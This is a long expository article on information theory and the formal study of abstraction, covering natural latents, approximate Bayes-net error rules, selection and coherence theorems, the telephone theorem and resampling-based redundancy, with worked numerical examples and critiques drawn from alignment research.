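# Information theory and the formal study of abstraction: natural latents, the good regulator theorem and selection theorems

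## The informal claims and the information measures used to state them

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 as a theory of sending messages over noisy channels, and its quantities are now also used in statistics, physics and machine learning. In recent years, a small group of researchers has used them to study whether different minds that look at the same world must end up with the same concepts. This is an old philosophical question, and the researchers hope to answer it with a theorem. Much of their work comes out of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

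The natural abstraction hypothesis is the informal claim that the world allows good compact summaries of its details. Many kinds of mind, it adds, will converge on the same summaries. Its main advocate is John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who explained it in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, with the help of a water bottle. The bottle contains something like a mole of particles, yet six numbers fix where it is and which way it points, plus a few more for the lid. Anyone who wants to pick it up needs those few numbers and can ignore the rest. (Wentworth's fuller version also holds that humans mostly use the natural summaries, and that these consist of information which still matters far away.)

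A selection theorem shows that a system selected for doing well at something will have a particular internal property. The theorem need not mention selection. It is enough to prove that every top performer has the property, provided that evolution, the training of a neural network or competition for profit then favours top performers. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post by Wentworth on the web forum LessWrong, proposed gathering such results into a research programme. Wentworth later said on the podcast AXRP that the name was a bad one.

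### Why alignment researchers want proofs

A trained neural network is a huge array of numbers that nobody can read directly. If many minds converge on the same concepts, human concepts should be somewhere in those numbers, and a researcher with the right mathematics could look for them. Wentworth also argued in the interview that people care about trees, windows and trousers, and hardly at all about fluctuations of quantum fields. A theory of which summaries are natural would therefore greatly reduce the number of things human values could be about.

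His favourite evidence is that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. A learner who treated all those sortings as equally likely would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, so the baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts before anyone says the word. This is a good argument that human learners have strong expectations about concepts, but a weaker one that a machine would have the same expectations, since babies share a brain design with the adults who teach them.

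Hopes for selection theorems were at least as high. johnswentworth expected that good enough theorems would get us "most of the way to solving the hardest parts of ...". Rohin Shah, summarising johnswentworth's post for an alignment research newsletter, asked how the theorems would lead to solutions if there turned out to be a problem. johnswentworth replied that the field does not yet know what kind of thing a human value is, or what to look for inside a network that might have its own goals, and that selection theorems could provide both answers. A later commenter, Thomas Kwa, liked the post but had seen little research on selection theorems in the couple of years after it.

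Convergence may also be a fact that needs no proof. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) lists signs of it: human language works at all, neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and engineers can merge separately trained networks with some success. Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee, but two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internals, an obstacle they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Agreement about predictions therefore does not bring agreement about concepts without some further condition, which takes some definitions to state.

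### Uncertainty and shared information

The definitions are standard. Polyanskiy and Wu (2025), in *Information theory*, build the subject up from Shannon's theory to statistical learning. Start with a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x). Its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all values of x. An outcome of probability 1/8 contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, weighted by how often it occurs. Entropy is, near enough, the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good questioner needs to pin X down. (For a single draw the best average lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1; over long runs of draws the cost per draw approaches H(X).) If you already know another variable Y, what remains is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the entropy of X under the probabilities you hold after seeing Y, averaged over the values of Y.

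One small example will do a lot of work. Let X be a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be a noisy copy that equals X with probability 0.9, whichever value X has. Before seeing Y you face H(X) = 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing Y you are 90% sure of X, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The difference is the mutual information:

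I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves, on average, in describing the other. A copy in which each bit is right nine times in ten carries just over half of the information in the original. In a thousand copied bits, about a hundred are wrong, and specifying which ones takes about 469 bits, so the copy provides only about 531 of the 1,000 bits needed to recover the original.

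The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures the cost of using the wrong probabilities. If the data follow a distribution P and you describe them with a code built for Q, the average number of extra bits you pay is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence is zero only when P and Q agree, and its value can change when they are swapped. Describing a 90/10 coin with a code made for a fair coin wastes 0.531 bits per flip, whereas describing a fair coin with a code made for the 90/10 coin wastes 0.737. If Q gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under P, the divergence is infinite.

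Mutual information is a special case:

I(X;Y) = D(P(X,Y) ‖ P(X)P(Y)).

This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode X and Y together using a code that assumes they are independent. For the bit pair, the true probabilities are 0.45 for each of the two matching combinations and 0.05 for each of the two mismatches, while assuming independence gives 0.25 to all four. The average excess is again 0.531 bits. The formula also shows that I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), and that I(X;Y) is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

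Mutual information does not change if you relabel the values of either variable one for one. This is convenient because the measure should not depend on whether a thermometer shows Celsius or Fahrenheit, but it also means that a scrambled copy of X scores the same as a legible one. Wentworth raised the extreme case on the AXRP podcast: a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally. He concluded that optimal behaviour alone cannot explain shared concepts, and that the explanation also needs something else, such as strategies that survive small changes in the data. A theorem stated purely in bits can establish that one mind's concept is recoverable from another's, but it will tend to leave open whether the recovery is easy.

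Conditional mutual information is the information that X and Y still share once you know a further variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(X;Y|Z=z).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Knowing Z can weaken or remove a dependence between X and Y. For example, shoe size and reading ability go together among schoolchildren, but much less so among children of the same age. Knowing Z can also create a dependence. Xie's *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from Duke University, gives an example where X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z is the total number of heads. Half the time there is exactly one head, and once you know that, either toss determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1/2 bit.

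### What a summary can keep

Suppose Z depends on X only by way of Y, as when someone copies a copy. One writes X → Y → Z and calls this a Markov chain; it means that X and Z are independent given Y, or I(X;Z|Y) = 0. The data processing inequality is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing Y into Z cannot add information about X. Xie proves this in two lines by counting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways. Taking Y first gives I(X;Y), and Z then adds nothing because X and Z are independent given Y. Taking Z first gives I(X;Z) plus whatever Y still adds, which cannot be negative. The totals are equal, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). For the bit pair, if Z is a copy of Y that is again right with probability 0.9, then Z matches X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and I(X;Z) is 0.320 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for I(X;Y).

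Sometimes processing loses nothing that matters. Let θ be an unknown quantity, X the data and T(X) a summary of the data. The summary is a sufficient statistic for θ if

I(θ;T(X)) = I(θ;X),

that is, if it keeps everything in the data that bears on θ. Xie's example is a coin with unknown probability θ of heads. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible sequences, but the number of heads is sufficient. Given that there were three heads, each of the 120 sequences with three heads is equally likely whatever θ is, so the order of the tosses is pure noise as far as θ goes. One could also record the heads in the first five tosses and in the last five separately. That pair of numbers is sufficient too, but wasteful, with 36 possible values where the total has 11. A sufficient statistic is minimal if you can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, and here the total qualifies.

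A minimal sufficient statistic comes closer than anything so far to a mathematical picture of a concept, because it keeps what matters and drops everything else. But what matters depends on θ, and somebody has to choose θ. The total number of heads is a poor summary for a gambler who has bet on the seventh toss. Two minds with different targets can each compute a minimal sufficient statistic correctly and keep different information. Any argument for convergence therefore needs a reason why different minds would have the same target, or targets that overlap a good deal. Wentworth's reason is that if a mind acts on faraway things, only information that travels that far can be useful to it, whatever it wants.

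To make "faraway" precise he uses Markov blankets. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for the variables A inside it if, once you know B, the inside is independent of the outside C:

I(A;C|B) = 0.

In the chain X → Y → Z, the variable Y is a blanket around X. A physical example is a closed shell around a house, followed through time. Nothing that happens in the house can affect the street without passing through the shell, so given a full record of the shell, knowing what happened in the house would not help predict the street. Wentworth told AXRP that the blanket can have any shape and need not be a surface in space. Y is a blanket because X and Z are independent given Y, which is a property of their probability distribution. The blanket may or may not coincide with a wall or a skin.

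### Latent variables and the graphs that describe them

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the data but that is not itself among the data. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die of unknown bias. You observe the rolls X₁, …, Xₙ and never the bias Λ, yet the bias explains why early rolls help you predict later ones. As a formula,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(λ) P(x₁|λ) ⋯ P(xₙ|λ),

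with the sum over the values of Λ (an integral, if the bias can vary continuously). Given the bias, the rolls are independent. In this setting a mind's concepts are its latent variables, and the question of convergence becomes whether two minds with the same predictions must have related latents.

Models that fit the same data equally well need not have the same latent variables, as the bit pair shows. Alice uses X itself as her latent variable and treats Y as a noisy copy of it. Bob uses Y as his latent and treats X as the noisy copy. Carol posits a hidden fair bit of which X and Y are separate noisy copies, each right with probability 0.947. In her model the two copies agree when both are right (probability 0.897) or both are wrong (0.003), which adds up to 0.9. All three models give the same probabilities for X and Y, so no amount of data on X and Y could tell them apart. In all three,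 the observed bits are also independent given the latent. Yet knowing the value of Bob's latent still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. This is a two-bit version of Quine's problem, and a guarantee of convergence has to say what rules it out. Wentworth and Lorell do so with two conditions on a latent. It should be a mediator, which means the observables are independent given the latent, and a redund, which means it can be worked out from each observable alone. All three latents here are mediators, but none is a redund.

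They state such conditions with Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows join variables and never lead back round in a loop. People often read the arrows as causes. Here a diagram is only shorthand for an equation, a factorization of the joint distribution in which each variable depends on its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁|parents of y₁) × ⋯ × P(yₙ|parents of yₙ).

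A distribution satisfies the diagram if the equation holds. Different diagrams can therefore express the same condition. For example, X → Y → Z, its reversal Z → Y → X, and the fork X ← Y → Z are all equivalent to I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Only missing arrows constrain the distribution, so an arrow between two variables does not imply that they are dependent. Mutually independent variables satisfy every diagram over them, because a diagram may include unnecessary arrows.

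Real data almost never satisfy such an equation exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assign each diagram an error, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one on the right-hand side of the equation. A diagram of the bit pair with an arrow from X to Y has an error of zero. Without the arrow, the error is 0.531 bits, which is the mutual information between X and Y.

### Three questions to put to each result

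It helps to ask separately what a result assumes, what it proves (or measures, if it is an experiment), and what gap remains between that and the informal claim people draw from it. The coherence theorems, the best-known examples of selection theorems that johnswentworth gives, show why. They concern an agent that faces bets. In his summary, if no other strategy dominates the agent's strategy (does at least as well in every case and better in some), then the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. The informal argument adds that evolution and training should weed out dominated strategies, and concludes that capable systems will have utility functions.

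The first problem is that the theorems implicitly assume that preferences do not depend on the path taken. Markets violate this assumption while remaining unexploitable. Wentworth told AXRP that he had tried to find the utility function of a financial market. Markets do not have one, even though the theorems suggest they should, because it is notoriously hard to extract free money from them. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and after some trading hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one for the other depends on who grew rich along the way. If the traders who favour Apple did, Apple's price will be higher. Wentworth responded by repairing the theorem. In a review of Wentworth's post, DragonGod took the failure as a warning about the whole programme, arguing that theorems about "agents" may not cover the systems that matter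 and that language models with only their initial training already fit the description badly.

Even where the assumptions hold, the proof covers only behaviour. An agent that acts as if it maximised a utility function may have no such function stored inside it, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without computing one. Someone who wants to find a neural network's goals by examining its internals therefore still has most of the work to do.

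## Approximate independence and approximate sufficiency: how errors are measured and added

A mediator, a redund and a Markov blanket each require some conditional mutual information or conditional entropy to be exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data. For example, if the same hand throws a die with a chipped corner every time, the rolls end up very slightly dependent. Even if two variables were independent, a finite sample would usually show a little dependence by chance. Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, points out that nearly all methods that learn a graph from data rely on independences that hold to a large degree but cannot be expected to hold exactly. Exact sufficiency is also often unattainable, according to *How to evaluate the sufficiency and complementarity of summary statistics for cosmic fields* (2025), which deals with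 summaries of maps of the universe.

A theorem that assumes exact zeros therefore applies to hardly anything, unless its conclusion stays nearly true when its assumptions are nearly true. Only some theorems have this property, and identifying them requires a way to measure how far the assumptions and the conclusion are from holding exactly.

### Three conditions and their errors in bits

A diagram's factorization error is the KL divergence between the true distribution P and the product of factors that the diagram specifies. For the conditions that matter here, this error reduces to a conditional mutual information or a conditional entropy.

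Take "X and Y are independent given Z", drawn as X ← Z → Y. The diagram prescribes P(z)P(x|z)P(y|z), while the true distribution is P(z)P(x,y|z). The factor P(z) cancels, leaving

error = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [P(x,y|z) / (P(x|z)P(y|z))] = I(X;Y|Z).

For "Y is a function of X", Wentworth and Lorell draw the odd-looking diagram Y ← X → Y, in which Y appears twice. It means that Y is independent of an exact copy of itself once you know X, which is possible only if X leaves nothing about Y uncertain. Putting Y in both places in the formula above gives

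error = I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X).

For the noisy bit pair from the previous section, where Y equals X nine times in ten, "Y is a function of X" holds with an error of 0.469 bits.

The third condition is that a summary T(X) is sufficient for a target θ. The natural error is whatever the data would still tell you about θ once you have the summary:

I(θ;X|T(X)) = I(θ;X) − I(θ;T(X)).

The two sides are equal because T(X) is computed from X and so adds no information. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, call a summary ε-approximately sufficient if this loss is at most ε. They also prove that the loss equals the average KL divergence between the prediction of θ from the full data and the prediction from the summary alone.

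Suppose θ is a hidden fair bit and the data are two noisy copies of it, each right with probability 0.9. Together the copies carry 0.742 bits about θ. The number of ones among them is a sufficient statistic, so it keeps all 0.742 bits. The first copy alone carries 0.531 bits, so it is approximately sufficient, with an error of 0.211 bits.

### Four rules for combining errors

The proofs about natural latents work by combining diagrams. Each step takes one or more diagrams that P nearly satisfies and derives another, and the bookkeeping is bearable only if the errors combine in a simple way. They do, because KL divergence obeys a chain rule:

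D(P(X,Y)‖Q(X,Y)) = D(P(X)‖Q(X)) + average of D(P(Y|X)‖Q(Y|X)),

where P supplies the weights for the average. If you list the variables in an order that fits the arrows, so that no arrow runs from a later variable to an earlier one, the chain rule splits the error of a diagram into one term per variable:

error = Σ I(Xᵢ; earlier variables | parents of Xᵢ).

Each term is the information that earlier variables still hold about Xᵢ once you know its parents, and no term is negative. All four rules in the appendices of Wentworth and Lorell's paper follow from this in a few lines.

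The Frankenstein rule builds a new diagram out of parts of old ones. Suppose P satisfies one diagram to within ε₁ and another to within ε₂, and a single ordering of the variables fits both. For each variable, the rule copies the incoming arrows from either one of the two diagrams. P then satisfies the new diagram to within ε₁ + ε₂, because every term in the new error appears in one of the old errors, and adding the unused terms cannot make the sum smaller. The earlier post *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* also gives a tighter version that counts only the terms used.

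For example, let A and B be independent to within 0.01 bits, and let C be independent of A given B to within 0.02 bits. The first diagram has no arrow into B, and the only arrow into C in the second comes from B. The combined diagram has no arrows to or from A, so A is independent of B and C together to within 0.03 bits. The bound is exact here because I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;B,C).

The bound obtained by adding errors becomes loose when there are many of them. If each of n variables shares at most ε bits with all the others together, the rule shows that the variables are jointly independent to within nε bits. For a thousand variables and ε = 0.01, that is 10 bits, which is almost no guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell address this by grouping the data, so that a thousand die rolls become two observables of 500 rolls each.

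Factorization transfer concerns a model Q that satisfies a diagram exactly. If D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the same diagram to within ε. To prove it, split D(P‖Q) by the chain rule. The term for Xᵢ is

I(Xᵢ; earlier variables | parents of Xᵢ) + average of D(P(Xᵢ|parents)‖Q(Xᵢ|parents)).

The first part is P's own error on the diagram. The second part is never negative, so dropping it can only lower the total. So if a model that treats a real die's rolls as fair and independent is within ε of the truth, the real rolls are independent to within ε. The bound can be very loose. Two independent tosses of a 90/10 coin diverge from a fair-coin model by 1.06 bits, but their dependence is zero, because all of the divergence comes from the model's wrong bias.

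Under the bookkeeping rule, weakening a diagram never increases its error. If every distribution that satisfies diagram G₁ exactly also satisfies G₂ exactly, then P's error on G₂ is at most its error on G₁. To prove this, let Q be the product obtained by factoring P according to G₁. P's error on G₁ is the divergence D_KL(P‖Q). Q satisfies G₁ and therefore G₂, so by factorization transfer P's error on G₂ is at most this divergence. It follows that adding an arrow never increases the error, provided it creates no directed cycle. Reversing a Markov chain leaves the error unchanged, since each direction implies the other.

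*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* originally listed several separate rules for when one diagram implies another. One of them, on reordering a fully connected group of variables, fails when arrows enter the group from outside. The single rule above later replaced the list.

The last rule is called the "dangly bit" lemma. If Y is a function of X to within ε, and a diagram containing X holds to within ε′, then the diagram with Y added as an extra child of X holds to within ε + ε′. By the chain rule, the extra error is I(Y;Z|X), where Z stands for the other variables in the diagram. This is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty left in Y once X is known, which is at most ε.

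Suppose X is the day's rainfall in millimetres and Y is a clerk's note of "wet" or "dry", which is wrong one time in a hundred whatever the rainfall. Then H(Y|X) is 0.081 bits. If a diagram relating rainfall to river levels holds to within 0.02 bits, it still holds to within 0.101 bits after the note is added. The actual increase in error may well be zero, because only mistakes related to the river contribute to it.

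### An exact rule that fails under approximation

Kenig shows that not every valid argument about independence still holds approximately when its assumptions are slightly wrong. But for any independence that d-separation, the standard graphical test, finds in a Bayes net, the error is at most the sum of the errors in the independences used to build the net, which agrees with the bookkeeping rule.

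The counterexample is the intersection axiom, a standard rule for distributions in which every combination of values has positive probability. It says that if A is independent of B given C, and independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. Consider three bits that nearly always agree. All zeros and all ones each have probability 0.497, and each of the other six combinations has probability 0.001. Once C is known, B adds almost no information about A, and the same is true with B and C exchanged, so both assumptions hold to within 0.013 bits. But A shares 0.975 bits of information with B and C together. Kenig uses this distribution as a building block to prove that, for every finite factor λ, there is a distribution whose error in the conclusion exceeds λ times the total error in the assumptions.

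The Frankenstein rule avoids this problem because it lets you choose between the arrow from C to A in one diagram and the arrow from B to A in the other, but doesn't let you drop both. Undirected graphs, often called Markov networks, do depend on the intersection axiom. If the pairwise independences behind such a graph hold only approximately, the larger independences that people read off it are not guaranteed to hold.

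### What a small error guarantees

Bits of divergence are hard to picture, whereas the total variation distance has a direct meaning. TV(P,Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If it is 0.06, then no yes-or-no question about the variables has an answer whose probability differs by more than six percentage points. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. With D in bits,

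TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q) × ln 2 / 2).

An error of 0.01 bits therefore guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.059. An error of 0.12 bits, the bound that Wentworth and Lorell reach in an example about medians of coin flips, guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.20. The guaranteed distance grows with the square root of the error, so halving it requires cutting the error to a quarter of its size. Lin and Mei bound how badly a learned summary can do on a later task, and part of their bound also grows with the square root of the information lost.

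Above about 2.9 bits, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − 2^(−D)), is always below 1, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) reports that it becomes tighter than Pinsker's at 1.594 nats, or 2.3 bits. This is of little practical help, since at 10 bits the bound still allows a distance of 0.9995.

For "Y is a function of X", a more useful guarantee is that the best guess of Y from X is wrong with probability at most half of H(Y|X), measured in bits. If H(Y|X) is 0.12 bits, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time.

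All of these are averages over P, and averages hide rare failures. Let Z be a warning light that is on one time in a thousand. While it is off, X and Y are independent fair bits, and while it is on, they are identical. Then

I(X;Y|Z) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 bits.

This is an excellent approximation by any ordinary standard, but when the light is on, the model is completely wrong about whether X and Y are related. The error also depends on the distribution used to weight the cases. If the light were always on, the same conditional probabilities would give an error of one full bit. A small factorization error therefore supports claims about typical cases under the distribution used to calculate it, but claims about emergencies or new environments need a separate argument.

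### Why KL divergence, and what the alternatives offer

Total variation could itself be the error measure. Another candidate is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to the even mixture of the two:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q and shows you one draw from the chosen distribution, JS is the number of bits you learn about the toss from the draw, which is at most one.

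Ding, Daskalakis and Feizi (2020), in *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs*, compared these measures when P and Q both satisfy the same Bayes net. The divergence between P and Q is at most a constant times the sum of the divergences between local pieces, each consisting of one variable and its parents. The last column of the table gives the constant they proved for each measure.

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Triangle inequality | Chain rule | Constant over a Bayes net |
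|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to 1 bit | yes | for its square root | no | 1.44 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | no | 2 |

The four proofs above need the chain rule and the fact that its terms are never negative. Both alternatives lack the chain rule, and no bounded measure could have it in the same form. For example, describing a 90/10 coin with a fair-coin code wastes 0.531 bits per flip, or 531 bits over a thousand flips, but a measure with a maximum of 1 cannot keep growing with each flip. All three measures here are f-divergences, a large family based on the ratio of P to Q. The course notes *8 f-Divergence* state that KL is the only member of this family with the chain rule.

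KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The divergence from a fair coin to a 90/10 coin is 0.737 bits, and from the 90/10 coin to a 99/1 coin it is 0.208 bits. These add up to 0.945 bits, but the divergence directly from the fair coin to the 99/1 coin is 2.33 bits. An argument that passes through several intermediate distributions may therefore fail to bound the total KL error. An attempted proof about resampling latent variables failed when errors were measured in KL. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired it using the triangle inequality for the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

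An error can also be small in one measure and large in another. If X and Y in the warning-light example instead share a thousand random bits while the light is on, the KL error rises to one bit, but total variation stays below 0.001 because it depends on how often the model fails, regardless of how many bits are involved. JS, in bits, is never larger than total variation, so it also stays below 0.001. A theorem proved with JS errors therefore does not automatically give a useful bound in KL. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a bound on KL in terms of total variation, but it requires every probability under Q to be above some minimum, and it weakens as that minimum decreases.

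KL has the clearest interpretation when one distribution is the truth and the other is a model of it, as a commenter on Lorell's post argued. This fits the case of a diagram that P nearly satisfies well, since P is the truth and the diagram gives the model. Lorell still did not settle which measure is right for work on natural latents, or whether to restate the earlier results in terms of JS.

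## The telephone theorem: abstraction as information that survives over distance

In the game of telephone, each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. The words rarely survive to the end, though the rough length of the message often does. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats the physical world as a long game of telephone. Heat, light and sound from an object pass through many layers of matter before they reach anything distant, and most layers add noise. Wentworth argued that after enough layers, any remaining information must pass from each layer to the next almost perfectly. He believes most human abstractions are summaries of this information.

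### The theorem and its proof

Call the original message X₀ and the later versions X₁, X₂ and so on. They form a Markov chain, since each player hears only the player before. Let

fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀|Xₜ).

Let fₜ(Xₜ) be the probability distribution over original messages that a player should hold after hearing Xₜ. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) turned Wentworth's argument into a formal theorem, which states that fₜ(Xₜ) is a sufficient statistic for the original message X₀ at every step. It also states that fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞ as t grows, meaning that the probability of the two differing by more than any fixed tolerance shrinks to zero.

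The first part needs almost no proof, because a player who forgets Xₜ and remembers only what it implied about X₀ can predict X₀ just as well. This summary is also minimal, because you can compute it from any other sufficient statistic.

The second part starts from the data processing inequality. I(X₀;Xₜ) never rises from one step to the next and never falls below zero, so if it starts out finite it must approach a limit. Late in the chain there is very little left to lose. For any ε, however small, there is a step after which

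I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ) < ε

for every k. The equality holds because Xₜ₊ₖ adds nothing about X₀ for someone who already knows Xₜ. For the same reason, the conditional mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the beliefs of the two players, D(fₜ(Xₜ)‖fₜ₊ₖ(Xₜ₊ₖ)). Pinsker's inequality then keeps the average total variation distance between those beliefs below √(ε × ln 2 / 2). Beliefs that stay this close to all later beliefs, for every ε, have to converge.

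Suppose the message consists of two fair bits. Every player passes on the first bit perfectly and the second correctly with probability 0.9.

| Step t | Chance that the second bit still matches the original | I(X₀;Xₜ) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 1.320 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 1.0001 |

A player who hears "1, 0" at step 10 should assign probability 0.554 to the original having been "1, 0" and 0.446 to "1, 1". In the limit both probabilities are one half, and the four possible values of fₜ merge into two, which differ only in the conserved bit. Only 0.0083 bits remain to be lost after step 10, so the beliefs at that step are within 0.054 of their limit by Pinsker's inequality. The actual distance is also 0.054.

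However, fₜ keeps the second bit at every finite step. Even at step 20, the exact minimal sufficient statistic includes both bits, although ignoring the second would lose only a ten-thousandth of a bit of information.

### What the theorem leaves open

Wentworth stated the result in terms of deterministic constraints, quantities on which successive layers always agree. If two layers carry exactly the same information about X₀, then fₜ(Xₜ) = fₜ₊₁(Xₜ₊₁) with probability 1. But a chain that only approaches its limit may never satisfy this equation. The equation always fails in the two-bit chain, since the larger probability is 0.554 at step 10 and 0.543 at step 11.

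Information can survive over distance even when no exact constraint exists, as Wentworth showed with an example about pieces of string. Someone cuts two strings to match an original, each with an independent error of about 1 mm, throws the original away, and then repeats the process with each copy. After 20 rounds there are about a million strings, each typically 4.5 mm off, but their average is only about 1 mm off. Further rounds barely change this, because the error each round adds to the average keeps shrinking, from 0.7 mm in the first round to 0.5 mm in the second and less in each later one. Wentworth called this a big loophole. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, part of the appendix to Chan, Lang and Jenner's review, criticizes his later summary of the theorem for omitting it.

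The theorem also puts no limit on how much information survives. If every player repeats a million bits perfectly, the theorem still holds and the summary is a million bits long. Wentworth has cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, but the appendix rejects that reading. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires summaries to be compact, and any argument that they are must rest on facts about noise and chaos in our universe.

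One reader, commenting under Wentworth's post, found the mathematics close to tautological, since you need only remember what your evidence implies about X₀ and you cannot keep losing information forever. That is a little harsh, but the reader's other objection is more serious. The theorem fixes the thing to be predicted, X₀, and moves the evidence further away, whereas a concept of a nearby object should be a summary of X₀ that helps to predict many different distant things. Nothing in the proof shows that you can discard any detail of X₀ for that purpose.

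The limit can also leave out information that people care about. If the two-bit message had a third bit that each player copied correctly with probability 0.9999, the message would carry 1.98 bits about the original at step 20 and still 1.92 at step 100, but the limit would be exactly 1. The third bit would be a good concept for anyone within a hundred steps. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus of this kind in I(X₀;Xₜ) instead of taking the limit.

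### Choosing the blankets

The telephone theorem applies to Markov chains, so Wentworth constructs one from a physical system. He starts with a very large Bayes net of low-level physics, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours in space and time. He then draws a sequence of nested Markov blankets, each of which separates all the earlier ones from the rest of the net. Any influence of the first blanket on the tenth has to pass through the eight in between, so the blankets form a Markov chain.

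His example is measuring a toaster's temperature from a distance, with successive layers of air as the blankets. If each layer is predictably cooler than the last, no information is lost, because you can correct for the difference. But unpredictable air currents destroy the information.

The blankets can also follow one another in time. In a sealed box of gas, for example, each blanket can be a snapshot of all the molecules. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until almost every detail of the first snapshot is useless for predicting a late one. The information that survives is about the quantities that the dynamics conserve, namely the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Physicists use these same variables to describe a gas, which makes this the most persuasive example in the post. But the example depends heavily on noise, because under exact classical mechanics a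 complete snapshot determines every earlier one, and the mutual information never falls. Wentworth therefore appeals to quantum uncertainty, which chaos magnifies.

Which information survives depends on the sequence of blankets chosen. Suppose the box of gas is perfectly insulated. Snapshots through time preserve its energy indefinitely, but a series of shells moving outward from the box carries no information about that energy. The theorem applies equally well to both sequences, but energy counts as an abstraction only under the first.

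A parallel dispute concerns the boundaries of living things. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use Markov blankets to mark where an organism ends and its environment begins. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and co-authors distinguish two uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist without further philosophical assumptions. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff replied that a blanket in a model can represent a real boundary even if the organism does not literally possess a blanket. Wentworth does not need his blankets to mark real boundaries, so he need not take a side, but he still has to justify choosing one sequence of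 blankets over another.

### Redundancy defined by resampling

In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that needs no blankets. A gear's speed of rotation is a good abstraction, on this view, because you can estimate it from any small patch of the gear. The velocity of a single atom is not, since distant patches say nothing about it. To make this precise, start with variables X₁, …, Xₙ and call their joint starting value X(0). Pick one variable, discard its value, and draw a new value from its distribution given all the others. Repeat this many times, choosing variables at random, and call the eventual result X(∞). The redundant information is

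I(X(0);X(∞)).

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and usually want its samples to quickly become independent of the starting point, but Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that remains however long the procedure runs.

Two perfect copies of a fair bit have one bit of redundant information, because either copy can be used to restore the other. The noisy bit pair has 0.531 bits of mutual information but no redundant information. Each newly drawn bit matches the other with 90% probability, so repeated resampling works like a game of telephone and gradually erases all information about the original values.

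This is a problem in nearly every real case, where redundancy is imperfect. Suppose we have 10,000 measurements of a stick, each with an error of about 1 mm, and each round redraws the length from the measurements and then redraws every measurement from the new length. The length drifts by about 0.14 mm in 100 rounds, but by about 14 mm in a million. With any fixed number of measurements, all information about the original length is eventually lost, though it lasts for more rounds when there are more measurements. Wentworth therefore works with infinitely many variables, and the appendix lists as unfinished the question of how the number of variables and the number of rounds should go to infinity together.

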